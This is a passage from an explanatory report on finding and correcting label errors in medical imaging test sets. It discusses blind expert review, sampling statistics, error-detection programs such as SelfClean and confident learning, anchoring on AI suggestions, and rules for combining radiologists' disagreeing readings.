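For the blind question this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The team can estimate d and f from the cases with known answers. The estimate of f has to be accurate, because using 12% instead of 10% lowers the result to 2.6%. The correction can be large. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), one annotator labeled part of a difficult benchmark of everyday images without seeing its existing labels. Based on the annotator's answers, an estimated 41% of the existing labels were wrong, and allowing for the errors the annotator had missed raised the estimate to 57%.

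According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists record far fewer disagreements when they check colleagues' reports as routine quality control than in blind studies, where the rate can reach 30% or more. One reason may be reluctance to criticise colleagues, but blind studies also include more abnormal cases, which give reviewers more to disagree about.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Two physicians had approved its benchmark's tags, which mark whether a medical choice promotes or violates a given value. Eight physicians who had helped build or approve the benchmark then tagged the 50 cases again without seeing the approved tags. They agreed with the approved tags 70% of the time and with each other 59% of the time. Most of the mismatches are therefore probably differences of opinion,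 which are more common about values than about X-rays.

A visible label also influences what people see. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls "is this label in the image?" a leading question, because annotators often say yes to a similar but wrong category. For nearly 40% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Brady's medical example uses old mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists who reread them blind saw signs of cancer in 41%, while reviewers who knew about the later findings saw them in 75%.

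Hiding the original label from reviewers does not always lead them to find more errors, though. Guo compares two relabellings of the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In one, annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object, and 11.1% of the original labels counted as wrong. In the other, they accepted or rejected categories that software had proposed, and 15.7% counted as wrong. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images, so only about 6% of the labels are wrong in both.

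The two questions can be combined. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), reviewers of a set of medical exam questions first answered with the official answer hidden and said whether the question lacked information. They then saw the official answer and could change their minds. The researchers counted a label error only if a reviewer's final answer still excluded the official one. This procedure would probably be the best choice for the hospital, because the first answer is independent and the second removes many disagreements that the reviewer would not defend.

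### Four decisions about a flagged image

| Decision | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Better evidence supports another answer, or the reviewers firmly agree on one | A skin fold labelled "pneumothorax", with a CT showing no air |
| Remove | No label would make the image a fair test | A knee X-ray, or a second copy of the same chest X-ray |
| Keep with a flag | The label stands, but users should know of a weakness | A pale bedside X-ray that doctors had to read anyway |
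| Score as uncertain | Competent readers still disagree and no further evidence exists | A possible skin fold in a patient who never had a CT |

Removing disputed images is the quickest option and the easiest to misuse, because they are often the hard ones. If a system is right on 900 of the 1,000 X-rays but only 20 of the 40 disputed ones, deleting those 40 raises its accuracy from 90% to 91.7%. Reviewers can keep disputed images in the results by scoring them as uncertain, either accepting both answers as correct or reporting those images separately.

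Relabelling can also mean recording that a question has no answer. Ye and colleagues found 66 cases in MedCalc-Bench where the patient's notes did not allow the requested calculation. One question called for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. They recommend keeping such cases and making "not available" the correct answer. Benchmark designers then have to tell the tested systems that they may decline to answer.

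The last step is to publish a list of every change with the old label, the new label, the reason and the individual readings. The old version should stay available under its own version number, because earlier scores were calculated on it. Ye and colleagues published their recalculated labels, the physicians' answers and the raw output of the software they used.

### How many images to check, and how long it takes

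A team that cannot review everything can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If the share of wrong labels is p, the chance that 300 randomly chosen images contain none is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% this is about 5%. Reviewers who find no errors in 300 images can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of images.

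When the audit does find errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With n images, an observed error rate r and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Ten errors in 200 images give (0.0596 ± 0.0317) / 1.019, so the true rate is probably between 2.7% and 9.0%. In *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a physician checked 200 labels that software had assigned to pairs of events in patients' notes and judged 40 wrong, which gives a range of 15.0% to 26.1%.

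These ranges account only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels that the reviewers miss. If the reviewers catch 60% of wrong labels, finding none in 300 images shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate among labels for a rare finding. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays at 1% prevalence, 198 of the 298 positive labels were wrong. A random sample of 300 X-rays would include about nine positive labels, six of them wrong, and the overall error rate would come out at about 2%. Checking 50 of the positive labels separately would turn up about 33 errors. The hospital should therefore sample positive and negative labels separately. Software that ranks images by suspicion helps reviewers find more errors per hour, but the error rate can't be estimated from only the images it picks.

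The time needed depends mostly on reading speed. The estimate below assumes three readers, two hours of training for each, and one minute per reading. It also assumes that the readers disagree on 15% of the X-rays, and that two radiologists then discuss each of those for five minutes.

| | All 1,000 X-rays | Random 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Independent readings | 50 hours | 15 hours |
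| Discussions | 25 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Total | 81 hours | 28.5 hours |

### REVEAL-CXR, a review that started from AI labels

In January 2026, Wei and colleagues described REVEAL-CXR, the RSNA benchmark of 200 chest X-ray studies. They picked 1,000 candidates from 13,735 studies. Language models had already labeled these candidates. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and then Phi-4-Reasoning matched them to the benchmark's 12 labels.

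Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries reviewed the studies. Three of them independently assessed each study, for a total of 3,000 readings, and nobody could do more than 300. They saw the X-ray and the AI's list of findings, but not the report or each other's answers, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". They used "agree mostly" and "disagree" inconsistently, so the researchers merged the two. A practice round could have revealed this problem.

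The researchers dropped 619 of the 1,000 studies because at least two of the three radiologists did not fully accept the AI's list. From the remaining 381, they kept the 123 that had a less common finding and added the 77 with the most findings.

They also calculated agreement for each finding. If a radiologist had rejected the AI's list, GPT-4o used the radiologist's note to write a revised list. Many notes were missing, so only 681 studies had a majority list for comparison. Gwet's AC1, in the last column, is an agreement statistic that is less distorted than kappa when a finding is rare.

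| Finding | Share of studies | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 84.6% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Lymphadenopathy | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Aneurysm | 2.5% | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Lung nodule | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Pleural thickening | 4.8% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Interstitial opacity | 23.0% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.8% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Pleural effusion | 45.5% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 5.5% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
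| Enlarged heart | 46.0% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Lung mass | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Hiatal hernia | 1.7% | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The low kappa for lymphadenopathy is mostly because the finding is rare, since the AC1 is 0.98. Airspace opacity is low on both measures, so the radiologists did disagree about it. The label is broad, covering collapsed lung, pneumonia and bleeding.

The benchmark includes only studies for which at least two radiologists accepted the AI's list unchanged, so it contains none of the majority corrections. This selection rule removed many of the cases that radiologists disputed, although Wei and colleagues argue that difficult cases are the most valuable for testing AI. The benchmark records whether two or all three radiologists accepted each list, so users can score the unanimous cases separately.

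### Do suggested labels sway the reviewers?

Wei and colleagues believe that checking AI suggestions is faster than labelling from scratch, though they did not time it. Suggestions can also help a reader catch a finding they would have missed. Brady cites 1,269 radiology errors, of which 42% were failures to report a visible abnormality and another 22% occurred because the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking. Only 6% came from relying uncritically on an earlier report.

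Reviewers risk anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer they see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, tested this on 223 physicians in two experiments. A fictitious AI classified each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The physicians decided whether to give the drug and could see whether patients recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well for everyone, so the classification was wrong. The physicians still gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 and 51, respectively. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0, but the physicians gave 67.6 and 47.2. Most physicians did not use the evidence from the recoveries they saw, which contradicted the AI.

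That task is very different from labelling X-rays. The physicians had no patient histories and had to notice a pattern across many patients, whereas a radiologist can check a suggested pneumothorax on a single image. The paper advises caution about applying its results to real decisions. But wrong advice about single cases also does harm. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received faulty recommendations from a language model put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the control group.

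The evidence from labelling itself is mixed. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three readers marked damage on 16 photographs of the retina by editing outlines drawn by an AI. They agreed much more closely than readers who had worked by hand, and 90% of the lesions in the final versions came from the AI. The paper attributes the agreement to the quality of the AI's outlines, but agreement would also rise if all the readers had accepted the same mistakes. One reader added 20 haemorrhages, about doubling the AI's count, while the other two added one between them.

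*Digital Registrar* provides the best evidence against a large effect. Two pathologists extracted data from 893 pathology reports while seeing a language model's suggestions, and from 196 of the same reports without them. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average. But a suggestion is less likely to sway someone looking up a stated tumour size than someone judging a faint line on an X-ray.

REVEAL-CXR's radiologists rejected most of the lists, but they may still have anchored on the 381 they accepted. Rejecting a list also took more effort, because they were then invited to comment. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to type in the right value after flagging an error flagged fewer errors. They also flagged fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

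Anchoring matters most when the suggestions come from the system under test, or from a similar one, because the system is then marked correct when it repeats the labels' mistakes. The hospital could avoid this by having its readers answer before they see the suggestion, though this would save less time. To keep the full time saving, it can instead measure the anchoring by having three other radiologists read a random 200 of the X-rays without suggestions. At one minute per reading, that takes ten hours in total.

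## Can software choose which images the experts should check?

If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, experts who check it in random order read about 19 correct labels for every error. Several programs therefore rank images by how likely they are to be faulty, so that experts can start at the top and stop when they no longer find faults. These programs find duplicates very well. They are much weaker at finding wrong diagnoses, and they tend to miss the wrong labels that most distort comparisons between systems.

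### How the programs rank suspects

Confident learning, introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019), uses a classifier's estimates of how probable each label is for an image. To apply it, the hospital with the 1,000 chest X-rays would divide them into five parts, train a classifier on four and use it to estimate the probabilities for the fifth. It would do this five times, leaving out a different part each time, so that every X-ray gets estimates from a classifier that was not trained on its label.

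The program then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the classifier gives that class on X-rays carrying its label. Suppose the averages are 0.80 for "pneumothorax" and 0.90 for "no pneumothorax". An X-ray labelled "pneumothorax" that gets 0.95 for "no pneumothorax" counts as probably mislabelled. One that gets 0.70 for "no pneumothorax" counts towards neither class, because neither probability reaches its threshold. From these counts the program estimates how often each true class received each label, and so the overall error rate. If the estimate is 4%, it lists the 40 X-rays where the probability of the given label is furthest below that of the other label.

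The method assumes that labeling errors depend only on the true class, so every healthy chest is equally likely to be labeled "pneumothorax". Skin folds break this assumption, because a healthy chest with a fold is far more likely to get that label than one without.

SelfClean makes less use of the labels. Gröger and colleagues, who describe it in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, first train a neural network on the images alone, teaching it to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and SelfClean uses the distances between these lists in three ways:

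- For near duplicates, it ranks pairs of images by distance, closest first.
- For off-topic images, it starts with every image as its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups. A knee X-ray among chest X-rays stays alone until late, and the images that join last go to the top of the list.
- For label errors, it finds the distance a to the nearest image with the same label and the distance b to the nearest image with a different label, and calculates b² / (a² + b²). Low scores are suspicious.

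If an X-ray labelled "pneumothorax" is 0.30 away from the nearest other X-ray with that label and 0.10 away from the nearest one labelled "no pneumothorax", its score is 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1. If the distances were swapped, its score would be 0.9.

Active label cleaning, the method of Bernhardt and colleagues, also takes the experts' time into account. An ambiguous image may need many readings before one label wins a majority, so the method puts clear errors first. Its score is the noisiness of the label (the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for it) minus the ambiguity of the image (the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is highest when it is torn between answers). For three X-rays labelled "pneumonia":

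| Classifier's probability of pneumonia | Noisiness | Ambiguity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Readers label the top-ranked image one at a time until one label has a majority, then move to the next image. The classifier can learn from the new labels along the way, and the process ends when the budget runs out.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that the ambiguity term made little difference on chest X-rays, and suspected this was because there were only two possible labels. The algebra supports their explanation. With two labels and a probability p for the given one, the score simplifies to (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/p), which falls steadily as p rises to 0.5. When the classifier contradicts the label, p is below 0.5, so ranking those X-rays by noisiness alone would give the same order.

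A simulation tested the method on 26,684 chest X-rays, about one in eight of which had a wrong label. Ranking the X-rays raised the share of correct labels from 87% to 90% with a third of the readings that a random order needed, though this was a modest improvement. The simulation drew the readers' answers at random, with odds based on the confidence that radiologists had recorded earlier.

### The 2021 study of ten test sets

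*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* made confident learning widely known. It covered ten well-known collections of images, text and sound, none of them medical. The software flagged suspected label errors, and five online workers checked each flagged item. In the two largest collections, they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. The workers saw each item with its official label and the software's suggestion, and could choose either, both or neither. The official label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

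On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items. The confirmed share ranged from 15 of 100 for a set of handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for a set of sound clips. The resulting error rates averaged 3.3%, with a low of 0.15% and a high of 10.1%. The study presented 3.3% as a minimum because nobody had checked the unflagged items.

Experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. The program had flagged only 11% of the collection, so the unflagged images contained about three quarters of all the errors.

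Many of those errors are debatable because the photograph showed two objects and the official label named one of them. Excluding these cases lowers the estimated error rate for ImageNet from about 19% to 9%. That is close to the 11.1% that Guo takes from a later relabelling, which also accepts a label if its object appears anywhere in the picture. Flagged photographs were more likely to have wrong labels, but about two thirds of the remaining errors were in photographs that the program had not flagged.

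The study also compared 34 systems on ImageNet. Removing or correcting the confirmed errors left the overall ranking largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 photographs with a wrong label and a clear replacement, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The study suggested that large networks are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels. It calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if such mislabeled photographs made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

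The way the study selected these photographs probably exaggerates the reversal. The study used a ResNet-50 to find photographs with suspect labels, and a photograph entered this group only if most workers agreed with the label the ResNet-50 had suggested. Networks that behave like a ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

### Six skin-image test sets, three experts and a stopping rule

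Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, applied SelfClean to six public collections of skin images. Most people assumed these collections were clean because they are small and their makers had curated them by hand. SelfClean ranked the images in each collection for each of the three faults. Three practising experts, one of them a board-certified dermatologist, then went down the lists and answered yes-or-no questions, without seeing where each image ranked. An image counted as faulty only if all three experts said it was.

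Each expert was to stop after 58 "no" answers in a row. The number comes from the same reasoning as the sample sizes for a random audit. If 5% of the images were faulty and faults came at random, the chance of n clean images in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = (−2.996) / (−0.0513) = 58.4

Gröger and colleagues rounded down to 58, for which the chance is 5.1%.

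They acknowledge that the rule is a simplification. It fixes the fault rate at 5% instead of estimating it. It ignores the ranking, although faults should become rarer further down a good list. It doesn't account for how many chances an expert has to meet a long clean run, and there are many in a list of several thousand images. It also treats every "no" as correct.

Even if all of this held, 58 clean images in a row would only be evidence that fewer than 5% of the next images are faulty. In the largest collection, with 5,619 images, 5% is about 280. A good ranking makes that many faults unlikely, but the ranking for label errors was sometimes poor. In two of the collections, its AUROC against the experts' unanimous verdicts was 0.32 and 0.54, where 0.5 is random order. When the researchers varied the rule, they found a few cases of faults appearing after a long clean stretch.

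The table gives the number of faults that all three experts confirmed, with the number confirmed by at least two in brackets.

| Collection | Images | Off-topic | Near-duplicate pairs | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED-NODE | 170 | 3 (8) | 1 (1) | 2 (15) |
| PH2 | 200 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| DDI | 656 | 3 (8) | 6 (6) | 8 (43) |
| Derm7pt | 2,022 | 1 (1) | 9 (9) | 2 (15) |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 | 2 (12) | 56 (66) | 3 (8) |
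| SD-128 | 5,619 | 3 (4) | 156 (167) | 4 (12) |
| Total | 10,965 | 12 (33) | 228 (249) | 19 (93) |

Requiring all experts to agree removed 8% of the duplicates and 80% of the label errors that a majority had confirmed. The estimated number of wrong labels therefore depends heavily on how many experts must agree.

Compared with checking everything, the protocol cut the work by a factor of 14 for off-topic images, 12 for label errors and about 32,500 for duplicates. The factor for duplicates is so large because checking every possible pair would take millions of comparisons. It may also overstate how much work the rule saves, since the rule requires each expert to see 58 clean pairs in a row before stopping. The published factors imply that the experts' shared review of duplicates covered only 49 pairs in DDI and 37 in Derm7pt. In SD-128 it covered 171 pairs, but all three experts called 156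 of them duplicates, so none of the experts can have seen 58 clean pairs in a row. At least one expert must have stopped early, and SD-128 probably contains more duplicates. For small collections, the protocol reduced the work of finding label errors only slightly, by a factor of 1.5 for MED-NODE and 2.2 for DDI.

Gröger and colleagues removed the off-topic images and one image from each duplicate pair, then tested two existing skin cancer systems on the original and cleaned test sets. In most comparisons the AUROC did not change measurably. The largest change was a fall of 1.0 point (margin of error 0.2 to 1.9) for a system called DeepDerm on DDI, caused by removing nine of the 656 images.

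Three laypeople also repeated the work on three of the collections. On the many duplicates in SD-128, they agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. The same was true for off-topic images, except in SD-128, where the experts agreed poorly with one another. The experts did better on label errors. A hospital could therefore probably have trained assistants check for duplicates, leaving its doctors more time to check the diagnoses.

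### Testing the programs against 933 crowd workers

Most tests of these programs use errors that researchers planted. Real errors may be harder to find, since people tend to mislabel the images that are hard to read. Gröger and colleagues built CleanPatrick, first presented in 2025 and revised since, to test the programs on real faults. They collected 496,377 yes-or-no votes from 933 medical crowd workers on Fitzpatrick17k, the collection of skin photographs from online atlases. The workers came through a company that screens contributors for medical knowledge and pays prizes to the most accurate. Each photograph received about ten votes for each type of fault, and a statistical model combined them, giving more weight to more skilled workers.

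Nobody could check all 137 million possible pairs of photographs for duplicates, so a neural network matched each photograph with its nearest neighbour, and the workers judged those pairs. The confirmed groups then went into another round of matching. This ended after ten rounds, when the workers found no more duplicates.

Three dermatologists checked 400 items for each fault. The table compares their results with the programs' performance, all measured against the crowd's verdicts.

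| | Near duplicates | Off-topic images | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs affected | 3,556 (21%) | 613 (4%) | 5,346 (32%) |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Match between crowd and dermatologists | 96% | 96% | 67% |
| Best AUROC of any program | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Real faults among the first 100 suspects | 100 | 39 | at most 35 |

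SelfClean was the best program at finding duplicates, and the first 1,000 suspected duplicates it listed were all real. Two older methods, one comparing images pixel by pixel and the other by a short digital fingerprint, did no better than chance. The comparison may favour SelfClean somewhat, because the network that proposed pairs to the crowd resembles the one inside SelfClean. Gröger and colleagues, who developed both SelfClean and CleanPatrick, checked this by having experts judge 450 other similar-looking pairs. The older methods proposed 300 of these, and none were duplicates. A different neural network proposed the other 150, and 26 were duplicates. CleanPatrick's list of duplicates is therefore incomplete, but adding the missing ones barely changed SelfClean's score.

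A general-purpose outlier detector had the highest AUROC for finding off-topic images, while SelfClean scored only 0.67. But 52 of the 100 images SelfClean ranked as most suspect were actually off-topic, compared with 39 for the detector, so a reviewer with time to check only 100 images would do better with SelfClean.

No program was much better than chance at finding label errors. SelfClean had the best AUROC, at 0.58, while confident learning scored 0.48, slightly worse than a random order. A random 100 photographs would contain about 32 label errors, and no program found more than 35 in the 100 it ranked as most suspect.

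The programs had performed much better on planted errors. When the SelfClean team changed 5% of the labels at random on X-rays sorted by body part, SelfClean scored 0.99 and confident learning 0.97. In the same test on the skin photographs in DDI, they scored 0.71 and 0.68. The programs work well when the classes look very different and the wrong labels fall on typical images. Neither condition holds in a test set of similar-looking diseases whose errors are mostly on difficult cases.

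### Does the 32% count wrong labels or odd-looking photographs?

The crowd workers saw only a photograph and the name of a disease, so a correct caption could look wrong to them if the photograph was unusual for that disease. They were therefore instructed not to flag a diagnosis that was unlikely but possible.

The dermatologists' check suggests that this did not work well. A majority of the three dermatologists called only 33 of the 400 labels they checked (8%) clearly wrong. The crowd agreed with them on only 67% of the photographs, while never calling a label wrong would have given 92% agreement. If both figures refer to the same 400 photographs, the crowd and the dermatologists disagreed on about 132. Even if the crowd had caught all 33 errors the dermatologists found, it would have flagged about 165 labels, and the dermatologists would have rejected four fifths of those flags.

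The dermatologists' judgments are not a firm standard either. Their agreement was low (alpha 0.42), and they were working from a single photograph. They may have been too cautious about calling a label wrong, since a specialist can think of a rare form of almost any disease. SelfClean's fully automatic mode estimates that label errors make up less than 1% of Fitzpatrick17k, but this does not help much because the program ranks label errors poorly.

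The revised paper calls its label errors "implausible annotations", which is a better description of the 32%. That figure measures how often a diagnosis looks wrong to medically informed people who see only the picture. The share of patients who did not have the disease in the caption is probably much smaller, but finding it would require medical records that the atlases do not provide.

The programs also did poorly when judged against the dermatologists' 400 verdicts instead of the crowd's. SelfClean scored 0.56 and confident learning 0.55. These figures are imprecise because the sample contained only 33 errors, but they provide no evidence that the programs had found real errors that the crowd missed.

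### The wrong labels that a program shares

A program that flags images where a classifier's prediction differs from the label will miss any wrong label that the classifier also predicts. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 1,000 X-rays have wrong labels. System A's predictions differ from 30 of those labels and match the other 10, perhaps because it was trained on reports written in the same department. If the hospital uses A to choose which images its experts check, they can correct the 30, but the other 10 wrong labels stay in the test set and A's wrong answers on those images count as correct.

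System B is as accurate as A, with 950 right answers out of 1,000, but it comes from elsewhere and repeats only 2 of the 40 wrong labels. One of those 2 is among the 10 wrong labels that remain.

| | System A (picked the suspects) | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Score with 40 wrong labels | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Score after the experts correct 30 | 96.0% | 94.2% |

Before the cleaning, both scores were too low. Afterwards, A's score is too high and B's is still too low, even though every correction was right. A's false lead has grown from 1.6 to 1.8 points, and it is now more convincing because experts have reviewed the test set. Rechecking only the disagreements causes this bias, which can be hard to notice when a cleaning program selects the images.

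Real classifiers repeat a sizeable share of wrong labels. Guo reports that one ResNet-50 contradicted the official label on about a quarter of ImageNet's photographs, and that 28% of those labels were wrong. Since 11.1% of all the labels were wrong, the network contradicted roughly 63% of the wrong labels and repeated the other 37%.

Requiring more classifiers to contradict the label gives experts a shorter list of images to check, with a higher share of wrong labels. Guo found 1,892 photographs on which all 66 classifiers in one family contradicted the label, and 61% of these labels were wrong. These errors were only about a fifth of the wrong labels in the collection. To find the rest, a reviewer would also have to check photographs on which only some of the classifiers contradicted the label, and would find fewer errors per hour.

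In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026), Zhang, Shou and colleagues took 10,788 photographs of the retina, labelled for damage from diabetes, and switched 648 of the labels. Networks usually take longer to fit wrong labels, so their program tracked how well a network fitted each label over eight rounds of training. It found 488 of the 648 switched labels (75%) but also flagged 492 correct ones, so a doctor reviewing its list would find that about half the photographs were mislabelled.

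The 160 wrong labels that the program missed were typically on diseased eyes with small lesions or blurred photographs, or on healthy eyes with water spots or reflections. It missed 110 of the 324 healthy eyes labelled diseased but only 50 of the 324 diseased eyes labelled healthy. After cleaning with this program, most of the remaining errors would be healthy eyes labelled diseased. On the mislabelled photographs with water spots, a system that mistakes the spots for disease would score higher than one that correctly calls the eyes healthy.

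*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on medical images, confident learning raises few false alarms but misses many wrong labels, especially when the classifier itself has learned from faulty labels. The paper's alternative uses the network's internal numbers for each image, which wrong labels distort less than its final answers, and flags the image if they are closer to the typical pattern of the other class. The paper reports that this method finds markedly more errors with no loss of precision. The method still depends on a network trained on the faulty labels, so it could also miss an error that is consistent throughout the training data.

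Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for active label cleaning. They advise hospitals to train the selecting model on the test set alone and never to include it among the models being compared. They also suggest combining several models of different kinds. SelfClean trains on the images without their labels, so it cannot learn the labels' mistakes. It can still miss a wrong label when similar images have the same one. If every skin fold in the collection is labelled "pneumothorax", the images most similar to each one have the same label, and SelfClean flags none of them. The experts would see such cases only if they also checked a random sample of the unflagged images.

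### Why the 2023 team left the labels alone

In the dermatology protocol, Gröger and colleagues removed off-topic images and duplicates but did not change or delete any labels, even those that all three experts called wrong. Their main reason was selection bias. The experts saw only the top of SelfClean's list, which contains the images whose nearest neighbours have other labels, and correcting or removing only these would raise the scores of systems that represent images the way SelfClean does. In their later paper on SelfClean, they recommend more generally that people confirm every suspected fault in a test set, that nobody alter the labels, and that the benchmark's makers report how many problems they found. They concede that even this introduces some bias, because the program still chooses which images people look at.

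The other reason was that some of the collections take their labels from biopsies. A melanoma without pigment can look harmless in a photograph, so experts who judge by eye may vote that the label "melanoma" is wrong. This may have happened in DDI, whose labels rest on biopsies. At least two of the three experts rejected 43 of its 656 labels, more than in any other collection. If the hospital had let them overrule the biopsies, it would have replaced strong evidence with weak evidence, mostly in cases where the disease's appearance is misleading and patients most need a system that can still identify it.

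Gröger and colleagues instead published the estimated share of label errors for each collection and left any correction to the makers of the collections, who may still have the patients' records. If a system's error rate is about the same as the share of wrong labels, its developer should suspect that further gains come from fitting the labels' mistakes.

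## Whose judgement should settle a label when experts disagree?

When no biopsy or CT scan can settle a disputed label, the label has to come from readers who disagree. Teams use several rules to combine the readings, and these can produce different labels for the same image.

### Five rules applied to one X-ray

Suppose five radiologists read one of the hospital's 1,000 chest X-rays, from a patient who never had a CT. Reader A, who has 25 years' experience, and reader B see a pneumothorax, but readers C, D and E do not.

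| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most senior reader | Pneumothorax | A sees one |
| Majority vote | No pneumothorax | Three of the five do not see one |
| Unanimity | None | The readers disagree, so the team drops the X-ray or scores it as uncertain |
| Discussion | Either | It depends on who persuades whom |
| Latent-class estimate | Pneumothorax, 80% probable | B's "yes" carries more weight than any other answer |

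Keeping only the cases on which all experts agree gives the most dependable labels but removes the hardest cases. Wei and colleagues used a looser rule, keeping only the studies for which at least two of three radiologists had accepted the AI's list. Experts can also discuss the cases they disagree on. One might persuade the others by pointing out a faint lung edge behind a rib, or another might show that the line continues outside the chest, so it can't be the lung's edge. Some teams instead send disputed cases to one further expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that this expert's label is only one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have decided differently.

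A latent-class model estimates each reader's sensitivity and specificity from the readings of all 1,000 X-rays, and can then use them to weigh the answers for a single X-ray. A reader's "yes" multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and a "no" multiplies the odds by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

| Reader | Answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Odds multiplied by |
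|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 95% | 85% | 6.3 |
| B | Yes | 90% | 98% | 45 |
| C | No | 60% | 95% | 0.42 |
| D | No | 60% | 95% | 0.42 |
| E | No | 70% | 95% | 0.32 |

If 20% of the patients have a pneumothorax, the odds start at 0.25. The five multipliers raise the odds to about 4, which is a probability of 80%. B's "yes" is strong evidence because B hardly ever raises a false alarm, whereas the "no" answers from C, D and E are weak evidence because those readers miss 30 to 40% of pneumothoraces. If B had also said no, the probability would be about 1%.

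Similar rules exist for combining the outlines that readers draw around a lesion. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), researchers may trust the most experienced expert, or count a pixel as lesion if any, all or most of the experts included it. STAPLE, an influential method, weights each expert by estimated sensitivity and specificity, much as in the table above.

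### Five expert standards compared with pathology

To find out which rule comes closest to the truth, researchers need cases whose correct label they know from another source. *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, *Korean Journal of Radiology*, 2023) used 100 chest X-rays from Seoul National University Hospital. Fifty came from patients whose lung cancer was confirmed by pathology, and 50 from people whose CT scans showed nothing abnormal.

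Ten thoracic radiologists from seven institutions, with 9 to 18 years' experience, marked any possible cancer on the X-rays without other information about the patients. The researchers built five reference standards from these readings: the most experienced radiologist's judgement, a majority vote of seven, a consensus two radiologists reached in a meeting, a consensus of three at another institution, and a latent-class estimate from all ten.

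Ten other radiologists read the same X-rays, first alone and then, at least a month later, with Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that marks suspected nodules. The researchers scored these radiologists, and the program by itself, against pathology and CT and against each of the five standards. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Reference standard | Accuracy of the standard itself | Radiologists alone, as scored | AI alone, as scored |
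|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | – | 66.4%, 94.2% | 82.6%, 100% |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2%, 94.2% | 77.3%, 88.2% | 87.0%, 86.6% |
| Majority vote of seven | 68.8%, 100% | 83.8%, 87.9% | 94.6%, 85.5% |
| Consensus of two | 62.2%, 100% | 84.6%, 84.7% | 97.5%, 83.5% |
| Consensus of three | 60.4%, 98.2% | 84.8%, 84.9% | 94.1%, 82.1% |
| Latent-class estimate | 72.6%, 100% | 83.2%, 89.6% | 97.4%, 90.0% |

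The latent-class estimate came closest to pathology, but it still missed more than a quarter of the cancers. All five standards overstated the sensitivity of the radiologists and the AI, and understated their specificity. The majority vote, for example, found about 34 of the 50 cancers and labelled the other 16 as healthy. A radiologist who also missed those 16 was not penalised. The AI correctly flagged nine or ten of them, but each counted as a false alarm.

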